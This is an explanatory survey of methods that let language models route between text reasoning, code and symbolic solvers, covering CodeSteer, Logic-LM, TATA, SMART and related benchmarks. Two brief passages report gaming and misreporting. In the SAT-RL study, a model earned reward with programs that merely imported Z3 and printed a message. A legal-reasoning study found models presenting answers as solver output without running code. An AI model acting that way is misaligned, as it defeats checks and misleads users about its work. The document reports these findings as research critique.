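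The researchers normalised the headline scores as in the 2024 study, but against the best score any model or method reached on each task. CodeSteer solved 29% of the questions in a task called String Synthesis, more than any other method, so its normalised score is 100. O1 solved 2%, which gives it a score of about 7. Because normalising widens this gap from 27 points to about 93, the table also gives plain averages of the percentages solved.

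| Method | Normalised score | Plain average | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question alone | 53.3 | 46.7 | 566 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o, always code | 69.6 | 62.2 | 950 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o with Code Interpreter | 70.5 | 62.8 | 1,176 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o guided by GPT-4o | 74.8 | 65.9 | 1,193 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o with one-step router | 77.9 | 68.8 | 587 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o with CodeSteer | 86.4 | 75.2 | 4,693 | 63.8 |
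| DeepSeek R1 | 76.8 | 69.0 | 6,397 | 68.6 |
| o1 | 82.7 | 72.3 | not available | 70.5 |

The one-step router is another Llama 3.1 8B model, fine-tuned to choose once between text and code, using the same amount of data and the same types of task. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The CodeSteer time is for a controller running on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

### What routing once adds

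CodeSteer raised GPT-4o's normalised score by 33.1 points. Telling GPT-4o to use code every time, with no controller, gave 16.3 of those points. The one-step router added 8.3, and CodeSteer another 8.5 beyond that. On plain averages, the router scored about 6.5 points higher than always using code, and CodeSteer about 6.4 points higher than the router.

Some of the router's gain must come from GPT-4o writing better answers, not just from better choices between text and code. On Letter Logic Diagram, a grid-filling puzzle, GPT-4o solved none of the questions when told to reason in text, 12% when told to write code, and 31% with the router. Choosing the better of the text and code answers to each question would have solved at most 12%.

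The same pattern appears in the averages. Picking the better of text and code for each task, with hindsight, would give a plain average of 66.6, below the router's 68.8. The router could in principle beat that average by choosing well within a task, but the prompts also seem to have differed, since GPT-4o used fewer tokens with the router than with either the text prompt (1,110) or the code prompt (950). The gain from routing alone is therefore uncertain and may be smaller than 8.3 points.

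### What repeated guidance adds

CodeSteer's further gain of 8.5 points also has several possible causes. It gives GPT-4o more attempts than the router does, along with feedback from two checkers and advice on how to write the program. Chen and colleagues found that the controller's guidance often included a particular search algorithm or a way to set up the problem, so it covered how to program as much as whether to use text or code.

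The CodeSteer paper also tested simpler kinds of repeated guidance on five tasks. One was a fixed rule that asked for code in the first three rounds and then text. Another had GPT-4o follow the same plan but write the guidance itself. The fixed rule averaged 55.2% and GPT-4o's guidance 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for the one-step router and 77.6% for CodeSteer. Extra rounds without a trained controller therefore did little or no better than one trained choice. Most of CodeSteer's lead on these tasks came with its training.

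CodeSteer's largest gains over the router were on puzzles whose answers a program can easily check. The score on Game 24 rose from 43% to 93%, and the score on Eight Queen, which asks for queens placed so that none attacks another, rose from 52% to 78%. On multiplication, CodeSteer scored 95%, below the router's 100%. The researchers report that on some questions of medium difficulty the controller still chose text and the answer was wrong, the same mistake GPT-4o made with Code Interpreter in 2024.

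Removing parts of the system shows how much repeated guidance depends on feedback.

| Version | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CodeSteer | 88.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| Without DPO | 80.0 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| Without DPO or doubled weights | 79.7 | 70.9 | 77.6 |
| Without symbolic checker | 80.1 | 68.6 | 77.3 |
| Without self-answer checker | 78.5 | 64.2 | 75.0 |
| One-step router | 79.7 | 72.1 | 77.9 |

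With either checker removed, CodeSteer scored lower than the router, even though it still used several rounds. Another round helps if the controller has new information about the answer. Otherwise, the controller may accept a wrong answer or replace a right one. Removing the self-answer checker lowered the score by 17.1 points on unseen tasks and 9.6 points on seen ones, so the controller may need less outside feedback on the kinds of puzzle it was trained on.

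Doubling the last two rounds made almost no difference on seen tasks but raised the unseen score from 70.9 to 76.2. DPO then added 7.3 points overall. The losses from removing DPO and each checker add up to far more than CodeSteer's lead over the router, so the components' contributions depend on one another and can't simply be added.

The eight-billion-parameter Llama model was evidently better at giving useful advice than at deciding which answer was right. When the researchers fine-tuned it to combine a text answer and a code answer into a final one, it scored 62.4, slightly less than the 63.1 that GPT-4o scored when it combined the answers itself.

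### The comparison with o1

O1 worked entirely in text, so its comparison with CodeSteer is between a stronger model without a code tool and a weaker one with it. The difference is clearest on Sudoku, where o1 solved none of the puzzles and CodeSteer solved all of them. GPT-4o also solved them all without a controller when it was simply told to write code.

Sudoku accounts for most of CodeSteer's lead over o1 on plain averages. Across all 37 tasks, CodeSteer averages 75.2 and o1 averages 72.3. Without Sudoku, the averages are 74.5 and 74.3. CodeSteer scored higher on 15 tasks, o1 scored higher on 20, and they tied on two.

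CodeSteer lost to o1 by wide margins on some tasks. O1 solved every question in Blocksworld, which asks for a sequence of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks, while CodeSteer solved 52%. O1 also led by 96% to 56% on String Splitting, a puzzle about repeatedly exchanging machine parts, and by 60% to 24% on finding the code of a combination lock. Chen and colleagues take the overall result as evidence that reasoning models need symbolic computing. The results on Sudoku and counting support that view, but they don't show that guidance made GPT-4o a better reasoner than o1.

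CodeSteer also raised o1's average on five unseen tasks from 62.0% to 86.2%, with gains on all five. A strong reasoning model could therefore benefit from the system too. But the baseline was o1 answering in text, and the comparison did not include o1 told to write code. In the 2024 study, telling the earlier o1-preview to use code on every task was the best method, so the same instruction might have produced some of o1's improvement without CodeSteer.

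### Guiding other models

The controller trained only on runs with GPT-4o, but the researchers also used it to guide three other models on five tasks.

| Model | Target-number expressions | Eight Queen | Reversi | Card-game deduction | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% → 66% | 4% → 87% | 0% → 45% | 73% → 90% | 0% → 100% |
| Mistral Large | 25% → 34% | 60% → 41% | 0% → 33% | 47% → 48% | 0% → 100% |
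| GPT-3.5 | 12% → 29% | 0% → 16% | 0% → 32% | 25% → 9% | 0% → 95% |

Normalised scores rose by an average of 41.8 points, which Chen and colleagues present as evidence that the method works with models in general. Claude improved on every task, but the other two models each got worse on one task, so the advice didn't always help the model receiving it. Without Sudoku, Mistral's plain average rose by only six points, from 33% to 39%.

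The tasks also favoured the controller, because the researchers picked ones where it had clearly helped GPT-4o. They didn't report how the three models did when simply told to use code. The results show that the controller's advice can transfer, particularly to a capable model, but 41.8 points is a poor estimate of how much it would add on new tasks.

### The price of extra rounds

CodeSteer used about eight times as many tokens per question as the one-step router. Per 100 questions, it used roughly 411,000 more tokens and answered 6.4 more correctly, or about 64,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. The router used only 21 more tokens per question than GPT-4o alone.

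These counts leave out the tokens that the small Llama models processed in CodeSteer and in the router, so they understate both systems' total token use. Running times include the small models and show a larger difference between the router (20.1 seconds) and GPT-4o alone (8.2 seconds).

CodeSteer used most of its tokens on runs that failed even after several rounds. Its training may have contributed to this. The researchers excluded pairs in which both pieces of advice led to wrong answers. This avoided teaching the controller to give up too soon, but it also removed examples that could have taught it to stop when GPT-4o had little chance of succeeding.

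Running the controller on four H100s instead of one cut the average time by 29%, from 63.8 to 45.4 seconds. Both times are shorter than o1's 70.5 seconds, but o1 ran on OpenAI's servers, so the difference is weak evidence about which system needs more computation. The router would be a better choice for an application that has time for one extra model call but not for a minute's wait.

### Later uses of the design

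No independent group appears to have published a rerun of the trained controller on current models. The closest test is in *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers. While developing a model that learns to use code by reinforcement learning, they tried a CodeSteer-style loop on several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each model guided a second copy of itself, without the specially trained Llama controller.

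The gains were small. On 37 test tasks, only seven of them from SymBench, the loop raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 62.4% when answering in text to 64.4%. For three older Qwen models, the better comparison is with always using code, and there the loop scored 2.1 points higher on the smallest model, 2.2 lower on the middle one and 1.7 higher on the largest. The test left out CodeSteer's main component, so it isn't a failed replication, but it does suggest that the loop adds little by itself. That fits the weak results of CodeSteer's untrained alternatives.

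*TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses CodeSteer's design as one part of a larger system. It runs 15 differently instructed copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 models on each question and gives each copy the others' answers. Six copies have a steering module based on CodeSteer, along with code and web search. The whole group beat competing methods at similar cost, but that result doesn't show how much the six guided copies contributed.

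*Code Consistency Preference Optimization Verification for Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that CodeSteer gives no formal guarantee about its answers. CodeSteer's self-answer checker runs code, but GPT-4o writes that code and can misunderstand the question. The paper suggests keeping CodeSteer's guidance and adding a separate method to verify that programs give consistent results.

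## Choosing among logic solvers and other symbolic engines

A Python interpreter runs any valid program, but a logic solver accepts only problems written in its own formal language. The model therefore has to pick a solver whose language can express the question and translate the question into that language. The solver then carries out the search or proof, so the model doesn't have to work out a method.

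Four kinds of solver recur in this research:

- A logic programming engine, such as Pyke, applies if–then rules to known facts until it proves a statement or has no rules left to apply.
- A first-order prover, such as Prover9, tests whether a conclusion follows from premises that may contain "all" and "some".
- A constraint solver, such as MiniZinc, searches for values that meet a list of conditions, like positions for objects in a row.
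- An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, determines whether a set of logical formulas, which may include arithmetic, can all be true at once.

These tools overlap, but each has gaps. Pyke has no built-in way to write "either A or B, but not both", so *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, 2024) could not use it on FOLIO, a set of logic questions written by experts.

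### Logic-LM and its fixed solvers

In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) chose the solver for each dataset in advance. They used Pyke for PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, two sets of artificial questions about chains of rules, and Prover9 for FOLIO. They used a Python constraint package for the ordering puzzles in LogicalDeduction, and Z3 for AR-LSAT, which comes from the US law school admission test.

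The model translated each question using a few examples, and the solver ran the result. If the solver reported an error, the model could use the message to rewrite its translation. If a translation would not run, the system used text reasoning instead. With GPT-4, and without the repair step, the system averaged 74.5% over the five datasets, compared with 69.6% for text reasoning alone. On PrOntoQA, however, text reasoning scored almost 16 points higher than the system.

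The solver contributed less on the hardest questions than the average suggests. On AR-LSAT, only 32.6% of GPT-4's translations ran, and 60% of those gave the right answer, so the solver answered about 20% of the questions correctly. The reported score was 43.0%, with more than half of that coming from the text fallback. After repair, 39.8% of translations ran, but accuracy among those fell slightly, to 58.8%. Error messages can help the model fix ungrammatical formulas, but they don't show whether a formula misstates the question.

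### Letting the model pick the solver

In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed assignment of solvers with a language model that classifies each question and chooses among Pyke, Prover9, MiniZinc and Z3. An invented example is a puzzle in which a red, a yellow and a blue book stand on a shelf, with the red book in the middle and the blue book to the right of the yellow one. The question is which book is leftmost.

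1. The model classifies the puzzle as a constraint problem, because it asks for an arrangement, and separates the background from the question.
2. The router selects MiniZinc, the solver for that class.
3. The model translates the puzzle. Each book gets a position from 1 to 3, all positions differ, blue > yellow, and red = 2.
4. The solver returns the only solution: yellow = 1, red = 2, blue = 3.
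5. The model converts this into the answer, "yellow".

The researchers mixed 2,304 questions from five datasets, including one on whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. The text column below shows each model's best result from three prompting styles, with or without a hint about the problem type.

| Model | Right solver chosen | Right answers | After fine-tuning | Best text result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
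| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 92.1% | not tested | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99.3% | 73.4% | not tested | 67.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 92.9% | 26.2% | 59.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.7% | 12.6% | 50.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 8.0% | 41.0% | 48.7% |

The paper measures its headline 27-point gain for GPT-4o against the model's text score without the hint, 65.1%. That baseline also looks weak, because GPT-4o scored 43.5% on ProofWriter with step-by-step text reasoning, while *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 72.7% on the same benchmark. On FOLIO, GPT-4o scored higher in text with the hint (76.0%) than through the solver (69.1%).

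The routing figures also need care because Xu and colleagues assigned one correct solver to each dataset, so a model could score well by recognising which dataset a question came from. Their classification prompt made this easier by asking for a "trial description" whenever the model found a satisfiability problem, the class that contained the clinical trials. GPT-4o's 98% accuracy shows that it can sort these five datasets, but unfamiliar questions could be harder.

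Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare three symbolic languages more directly in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, where they had GPT-4 translate the same questions into each one.

| Language and solver | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming, Pyke | 93.6% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 69.3% |
| First-order logic, Prover9 | 98.8% | 95.5% | 42.0% | 79.7% |
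| Satisfiability, Z3 | 80.6% | 63.8% | 90.0% | 78.7% |
| Random choice | 88.8% | 77.5% | 53.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4's choice | 99.8% | 96.0% | 91.3% | 96.0% |

On the mixed set, letting GPT-4 choose the language beat always using the best single one by 16 points. (The abstract's figure of 25 points is the gain over random choice.) But within each dataset, choosing per question beat the best single language by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from identifying the broad type of problem, which Pan and colleagues had done by hand.

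A 2026 successor, *SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), shows that routing accuracy and correct answers can be only loosely connected. It uses Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to turn each question into a graph of entities, rules and constraints. A router then uses the graph to choose a solver, picking Z3 for many constraints, Prover9 for general rules, and Pyke for simple queries about relations.

| Dataset | Intended solver | Router chose it | Right answers |
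|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | Z3 | 100% | 57.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | Z3 | 100% | 90.8% |
| ProofWriter | Prover9 | 92% | 73.6% |
| FOLIO | Prover9 | 85% | 71.4% |
| PrOntoQA | Pyke | 53% | 100% |

Routing was worst on PrOntoQA, but the answers there were the best because Prover9 can also solve most of its questions. AR-LSAT had the worst answers despite perfect routing. Overall, the router chose the intended solver 86% of the time, and the system averaged 78.7%, compared with 74.5% for Logic-LM. However, the Logic-LM scores are those Pan and colleagues published for GPT-4 in 2023, so the two systems differ in language model as well as method.

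The intended solver may not be the best one for a given model. When Lam and colleagues ran the same questions through several solvers, GPT-4o averaged 92% with Prover9 and 74% with Z3. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did better with Z3, averaging 86% compared with 64% with Prover9.

### Wrong solver, wrong translation or timeout

Choosing the wrong solver can greatly reduce accuracy. When Xu and colleagues assigned solvers at random, GPT-4o's score on the mixed set fell from 92.1% to 29.0%, although this test also skipped the step that splits a question into parts. But models rarely choose that badly. GPT-4o got 7.9% of the questions wrong and sent 2.0% to the wrong solver, so perfect routing could have removed at most about a quarter of its errors. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the limit is under 3% of errors. Routing was a bigger problem on ordering puzzles with only three objects, like the one about the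 books. GPT-4o misclassified many of these, perhaps because short questions contain fewer clues to their type.

Translation is the main source of error in these systems. Some translations break the solver's grammar and don't run, while others run but misstate the question. If the model wrote `blue < yellow` in the book puzzle, the solver would put the blue book leftmost and report no error.

Xu and colleagues found that ungrammatical translations caused most failures in the open models, including DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4o's failures were mostly errors of meaning, in the translation or in reading the solver's output. The small models show most clearly that routing was not the obstacle. Qwen-2.5-7B chose the right solver almost as often as GPT-4o, yet answered only 12.6% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning it on about 5,000 of GPT-4o's translations raised its accuracy to 50.1% with the same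 router.

Ni and colleagues improved only the translation and kept Z3, the solver Logic-LM uses. The model drafts several plans in plain language and writes a program from each. The method discards programs that crash or don't leave exactly one answer option, then takes a vote among the rest. On AR-LSAT, without any fallback to text, GPT-4 reached 78.4%, compared with 19.6% for Logic-LM. None of this 59-point gain came from a better solver, but it required several translations per question instead of one. The filter also misses some errors, including the reversed book constraint, which leaves exactly one answer, so catching that error depends on the vote.

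*SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B to solve yes-or-no logic puzzles with five solver libraries. The model had to use a randomly chosen library for each puzzle, and it was rewarded when its translation of the puzzle was logically equivalent to the known correct formula. After training, it answered 97.2% of the test puzzles correctly, compared with 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.

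Without the random assignment, the model sent over 99% of its calls to Z3, but accuracy barely changed, at 97.0%. Removing the reward for faithful translation hurt accuracy more, lowering it to 91.2%, and the share of faithful translations fell from 94.0% to 80.6%. The model had learned to write programs that only imported Z3 and printed a message, which earned the reward for running a solver. These programs are an extreme case of the empty code that CodeSteer's symbolic checker looks for. Practice with varied solvers did help on unfamiliar puzzles, raising the model's score from 52.7% to 59.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5% on the same puzzles.

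Realistic text brings further translation problems. *Know Your Limits*, a 2026 study of legal reasoning, found that models added assumptions that were not in the source. Some also presented answers as solver output without running the code. But translation can improve. In *ASP-Bench*, Szeider (2026) tested an agent that repeatedly revised its logic programs in response to solver feedback, and it solved all 128 problems in the benchmark.

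Timeouts matter much less on questions like these. *SymbolLKG* averaged 122 seconds per logic problem, but language model calls took up more than 99% of that time. In program verification, *TLA-Verus* (2026) classified 1,989 failed attempts, of which three were solver timeouts, empty replies or crashes.

Choosing the right solver matters more when a problem is already in formal language and is hard to solve. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) gave about 1,000 such problems to two SMT solvers. Z3 solved 141 and CVC5 solved 321, usually within seconds, and on the rest they often ran until the 20-minute limit. Guidance from a language model helped more than a better choice of solver would, raising Z3's total to 701 and CVC5's to 659. *LLM2Cert* (2026), a system for verifying mathematical certificates, has the model rank all the eligible SMT solvers instead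 of naming one, so a poor first choice need not be final.

### Falling back to text

Logic-LM went back to reasoning in text when the solver could not run its translation of the problem. Xu and colleagues' router can do so when no available solver fits, but every dataset in their test had an intended solver, so the results provide little evidence of how well it makes that decision. Neither condition covers a translation that runs but is wrong, which was GPT-4o's most common failure.

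An alternative is to predict from the question whether a solver will help, as the basic decision rule requires. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) found that solvers helped GPT-4o when a problem needed a large search but little unstated knowledge. On hard zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house from a list of clues, GPT-4o scored 8.9% when it reasoned in text and 62.1% when it wrote Python for a constraint solver after seeing one example. On EntailmentBank, which requires chains of inference from facts in ordinary language, it scored 81.8% in text and 27.4% with the logic programming language Prolog.

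A solver uses only what the translation contains, so it can't answer questions that depend on unstated knowledge. Lam and colleagues give the example of a premise that people like Mark love barbecue, followed by a question about whether Mark is human. A reader can infer that he is, but a prover can't because the premises don't include that fact. A router could have the model reason through such questions in text, or the system could formalise only part of each one. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) translates only the passages that the model can formalise with high confidence and leaves the rest in ordinary language.

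Falling back to text helps less when the translation is better. On AR-LSAT, it added 23 points to Logic-LM's score with GPT-4 but only two to the score of Ni and colleagues' method.

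## Supervised fine-tuning on what each model can do unaided

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach a model to choose between text and a tool without a separate router. Whoever builds the training set must first decide whether each example solution should use text or a tool, and the right choice depends on the model being trained.

A model might multiply 4,827 by 3,916 correctly in text 98% of the time, while a smaller model succeeds 20% of the time. Training on an example that solves this problem with code would teach the first model to make an unnecessary tool call, and training on one that solves it in text would teach the smaller model to guess. The same training set can therefore cause tool overuse in one model and underuse in another.

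### TATA: trying each solution as an example

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude*, use the model's own results to choose whether to train it on text or code solutions. Their method, TATA, starts from about 15,000 training questions, half from the grade-school set GSM8K and half from the competition set MATH. An existing collection supplied many correct text solutions per question. GPT-4o rewrote them to do the calculations in Python while keeping the same reasoning, which left about 483,000 usable pairs of text and code solutions.

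The direct way to compare two solutions would be to fine-tune the model on each and see which helps more, but that would take far too long. TATA instead puts the solution in the prompt as a worked example, relying on research that treats such an example as roughly equivalent to a small training step. The procedure for each training question is:

1. Show the model the question with one of its text solutions, then ask it 100 other questions, called anchors. The share it gets right is the text score.
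2. Do the same with the matching code solution to get the code score.
3. Subtract the code score from the text score.

In symbols, for training question *k*:

*S*(text, *k*) = anchors answered correctly after the text example ÷ 100

*S*(code, *k*) = anchors answered correctly after the code example ÷ 100

*D*(*k*) = *S*(text, *k*) − *S*(code, *k*)

Each dataset has its own 100 anchors. To make them varied, the researchers sorted the training questions into 100 clusters by meaning and took the question at the centre of each.

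The rule for using *D* to build the training set differs between the two datasets, because every model tested leaned towards text on GSM8K and towards code on MATH. The training set includes text solutions for every GSM8K question and adds code solutions only if *D* is below a chosen quantile. For MATH, it includes code solutions for every question and adds text solutions only if *D* is above another quantile. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, the cut-offs were the 30th percentile for GSM8K and the 65th for MATH, so about 30% of the GSM8K questions and 35% of the MATH questions had both kinds of solution.

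Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 31 of 100 anchors correctly after seeing a GSM8K question solved in text and 36 after seeing it solved in code. *D* is then 0.31 − 0.36 = −0.05. If the 30th percentile of *D* across GSM8K is −0.02, this question falls below the cut-off, so both its text and code solutions enter the training set. If the model answered only 30 anchors correctly after the code solution, *D* would be +0.01 and only the text solution would enter the set.

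*D* measures how well a solution works as an example for other questions, not whether the model can solve the training question itself. A question that the model always gets right in text can therefore still enter the training set with a code solution. The scores are also noisy. With 100 anchors, a score near 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the difference in the example.

### TATA's accuracy and cost

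Xu and colleagues compared TATA with three alternatives on six mathematics benchmarks, four of which had supplied no training questions. The hybrid method writes code and falls back to text if the code crashes or times out. The ensemble method produces both a text answer and a code answer and has the model pick one. In the third, GPT-4o chooses the form of each training example without regard to the model being trained. The table gives average accuracy.

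| Model | TATA | Hybrid | Ensemble | GPT-4o's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.0% | 43.6% | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.4% | 59.1% | 58.7% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5% | 67.8% | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.7% | 70.4% | 68.4% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 71.7% | 71.5% | 68.8% | 65.9% |

TATA had the highest average for every model, but it led the hybrid method by only 0.2 to 2.1 points. The hybrid method scored higher than TATA on MATH for several models, including Llama-3-8B (56.1% versus 55.1%).

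The reduction in code runs is more impressive. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, averaged 71.6% accuracy when trained only on code solutions and ran code 2.68 times per question. With TATA, it reached about the same accuracy with 1.26 runs per question, but used only about 6% fewer tokens per generation.

### How much the individual labels matter

Most of TATA's gain seems to come from its default for each dataset. The researchers tested this on Llama-3-8B with a control that kept the defaults and the number of questions that appeared in both forms, but picked those questions at random.

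| Training set for Llama-3-8B | Average accuracy | Code runs, GSM8K | Code runs, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text solutions only | 58.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Code solutions only | 59.3% | 2.96 | 2.51 |
| Both forms for every question | 58.2% | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| TATA's defaults, extra solutions at random | 61.0% | 0.21 | 2.35 |
| TATA | 61.5% | 0.12 | 2.33 |

The random version gained 1.7 points over training on code alone, and using the model's own scores added only another half a point. The model mainly learned to answer grade-school problems in text and competition problems in code. It did the same on new benchmarks, running code about 0.2 times per question on simple word problems and about 2.5 times on college and Olympiad problems. That is useful, but a person could have set the same defaults by hand. When models chose a symbolic language for logic questions, most of the benefit also came from matching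 the language to the broad type of problem.

The table also shows that including every available solution works worse than selecting among them. When each question appeared in both forms, the model had no consistent pattern to copy and rarely ran code on MATH.

Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 45.0% when trained on data selected for it, 44.6% on data selected for Qwen2.5-7B and 44.1% on data selected for Llama-3-8B. This gives some support to the idea that each model needs its own selection of training data, but the differences are small enough that repeated training runs might change the order.

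GPT-4o's choices lowered accuracy much more, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the choice between text and code must suit the model being trained. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o chose text too often for hard questions. Trained on its choices, Llama-3-8B scored 47.2% on MATH, close to the 46.5% from text solutions alone and far below the 56.2% from code alone. Defaulting to text for competition problems would produce that result even if the best choice for each question were the same for every model.

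### SMART: marking the steps

A model should sometimes reason through one part of a question and use a tool for another. A single label for the whole question can't record this, so *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2025) labels individual steps. The paper's example is a person who remembers that Tim Cook is associated with Apple, then searches online for the company's newest chip.

Their dataset, SMART-ER, covers mathematics, facts that change over time, and vague requests that depend on the user's preferences. They adapted the questions from existing collections so that each combined something models do well with something they do badly. GPT-4o then built the solutions:

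1. It split each question into smaller goals.
2. Guided by the answers and annotations in the source data, it marked each goal as a knowledge step or a tool step. The researchers discarded questions whose goals all had the same mark.
3. It reasoned through the knowledge steps. For the tool steps, it wrote a call to run Python, search the web or ask the user, and continued from the result.
4. It added a short justification to every step, explaining why knowledge was enough or why a tool was needed.

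People checked 5% of the output at each stage and approved more than 95% of what they checked. The training set contained 2,671 mathematics questions, 1,287 questions about facts that change over time, and 997 vague requests. Tool steps made up 13% of the steps for the mathematics questions, 20% for the questions about changing facts, and 45% for the vague requests.

The researchers trained five Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the trained models made 24% fewer tool calls than the same models prompted with tools, and performed 37% better than each model's best baseline. Both figures are averages, and the results differed widely between domains. Tool calls fell by 65% in mathematics and by 40% on questions about changing facts, but rose by 33% on vague requests, where the models had previously asked the user too few questions.

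The 37% is an average of relative gains on five measures, three of which concern vague requests. In mathematics, accuracy rose by an average of only 1.2 percentage points, and it fell by 6.25 points for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. For the choice between text and code, SMART's main benefit was that it removed most of the tool calls with little loss of accuracy.

All five models learned from the same labels, although their abilities differed widely. Without tools, Mistral 7B solved about 17% of the mathematics questions and Llama 3.1 70B solved 70%. After training, Mistral made 0.60 tool calls per question, the fewest of the five, and Llama 70B made 0.94, the most. If the labels had matched each model's need for tools, the order should have been reversed. SMART seems to have taught the models which kinds of steps usually involve a tool, rather than which steps each model couldn't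 do without one.

Needless calls also remained common. Qian and colleagues measured the share of all questions on which a model called a tool despite being able to answer correctly without one. For Llama 3.1 8B, training reduced this share from 66% to 38% on GSM8K. On the MATH questions it stayed at about 35%, even though the average number of calls per question fell by more than half. This may be because the researchers had discarded every question with only knowledge steps, which left the training set with no examples of answering entirely in text.

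### Labels from the model's own answers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, made labels that come closer to measuring need, which is whether the model would fail without the tool. They had the model answer each training question several times unaided, then estimated its confidence from either how much its answers agreed with each other or how many were correct.

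The two estimates can differ sharply. One of Xu and colleagues' examples asks for the greatest common divisor of 957 and 1,537, which is 29. Suppose a model gives the answer 87 in seven of ten attempts and 29 in the other three. Agreement gives a confidence of 0.7, while accuracy gives 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 would label the question "text" by agreement and "tool" by accuracy.

The researchers used these estimates in two kinds of training. In the implicit version, questions with estimates above a cut-off become examples of answering directly, and those below it become examples of calling the tool. The trained model chooses in a single pass, but if the price per call changes, the developer has to set a new cut-off and retrain the model. In the explicit version, the model learns to answer with a confidence score, and software calls the tool if the score is too low. The developer can change that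 threshold without retraining, but the model takes longer because it must write an answer and a score before any call.

The researchers tested both versions with a calculator for arithmetic, document search for the trivia set TriviaQA, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as the tool for MATH. The table compares ordinary prompting, where the model chooses for itself, with the implicit version trained on accuracy labels.

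| Model and task | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained | Calls, prompted | Calls, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 90.3% | 96.7% | 75.0% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 89.5% | 91.1% | 78.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 73.1% | 93.1% | 50.1% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 95.7% | 97.6% | 83.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trivia | 90.4% | 90.7% | 89.6% | 59.1% |
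| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 77.1% | 93.9% | 24.5% | 29.0% |

On arithmetic and trivia, tool calls fell by 34% to 55%, and accuracy rose slightly. On MATH, calls increased a little while accuracy rose by 17 to 20 points, so training mostly changed which questions the models sent to the tool.

Before training, Llama's choices about when to call the calculator were barely better than random. It got 63.0% of the arithmetic questions right unaided and 99.0% when it always used the calculator, so calling it on a random 75% of questions would have scored about 90.0%. Llama's own choices at that rate scored 90.3%. After training, it called the calculator on 45.2% of questions and scored 96.7%, compared with about 79% expected from random calls at the same rate. This is much stronger evidence of learned routing than TATA's half-point gain over random selection.

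Agreement labels were far less effective than accuracy labels. With agreement labels, the implicit version of Llama scored 80.1% on arithmetic while calling the calculator on 30.9% of questions. Xu and colleagues also calculated a net score by subtracting 0.2 of a right answer from accuracy for each calculator call. This score was 73.9 with agreement labels and 87.7 with accuracy labels. Making good labels this way therefore requires training questions with known answers.

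The tools in these experiments were unrealistically reliable. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "oracle tools" that return the correct answer. For the trivia questions, Xu and colleagues kept only retrieved passages that contained the correct answer, which a real search system couldn't do. Always using the tool gave 94.7% to 99.0% accuracy across the tasks.

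If a tool is nearly perfect, the benefit of calling it is almost the same as the model's chance of failing unaided. With an ordinary tool, the two can differ. GPT-4o got some date questions wrong in text but did even worse with code, so a label based only on its text errors could lead it to use the less accurate method. TATA does compare text with code when scoring, although on other questions.

### When the model improves

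A correct label can become wrong as training continues. If a model learns to multiply four-digit numbers without a calculator, examples that show it using one for those problems will train it to overuse the tool.

Fine-tuning on the labels may itself cause such a change. Qwen2.5 7B got 67.0% of the arithmetic questions right unaided. After explicit training on accuracy labels, it called the calculator on 28.8% of questions. If its text answers had not improved, its accuracy could have reached at most 95.8%, even if every call had fixed an error, but it scored 97.3%. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from better unaided arithmetic, which would mean that some of the original labels were out of date by the end of training.

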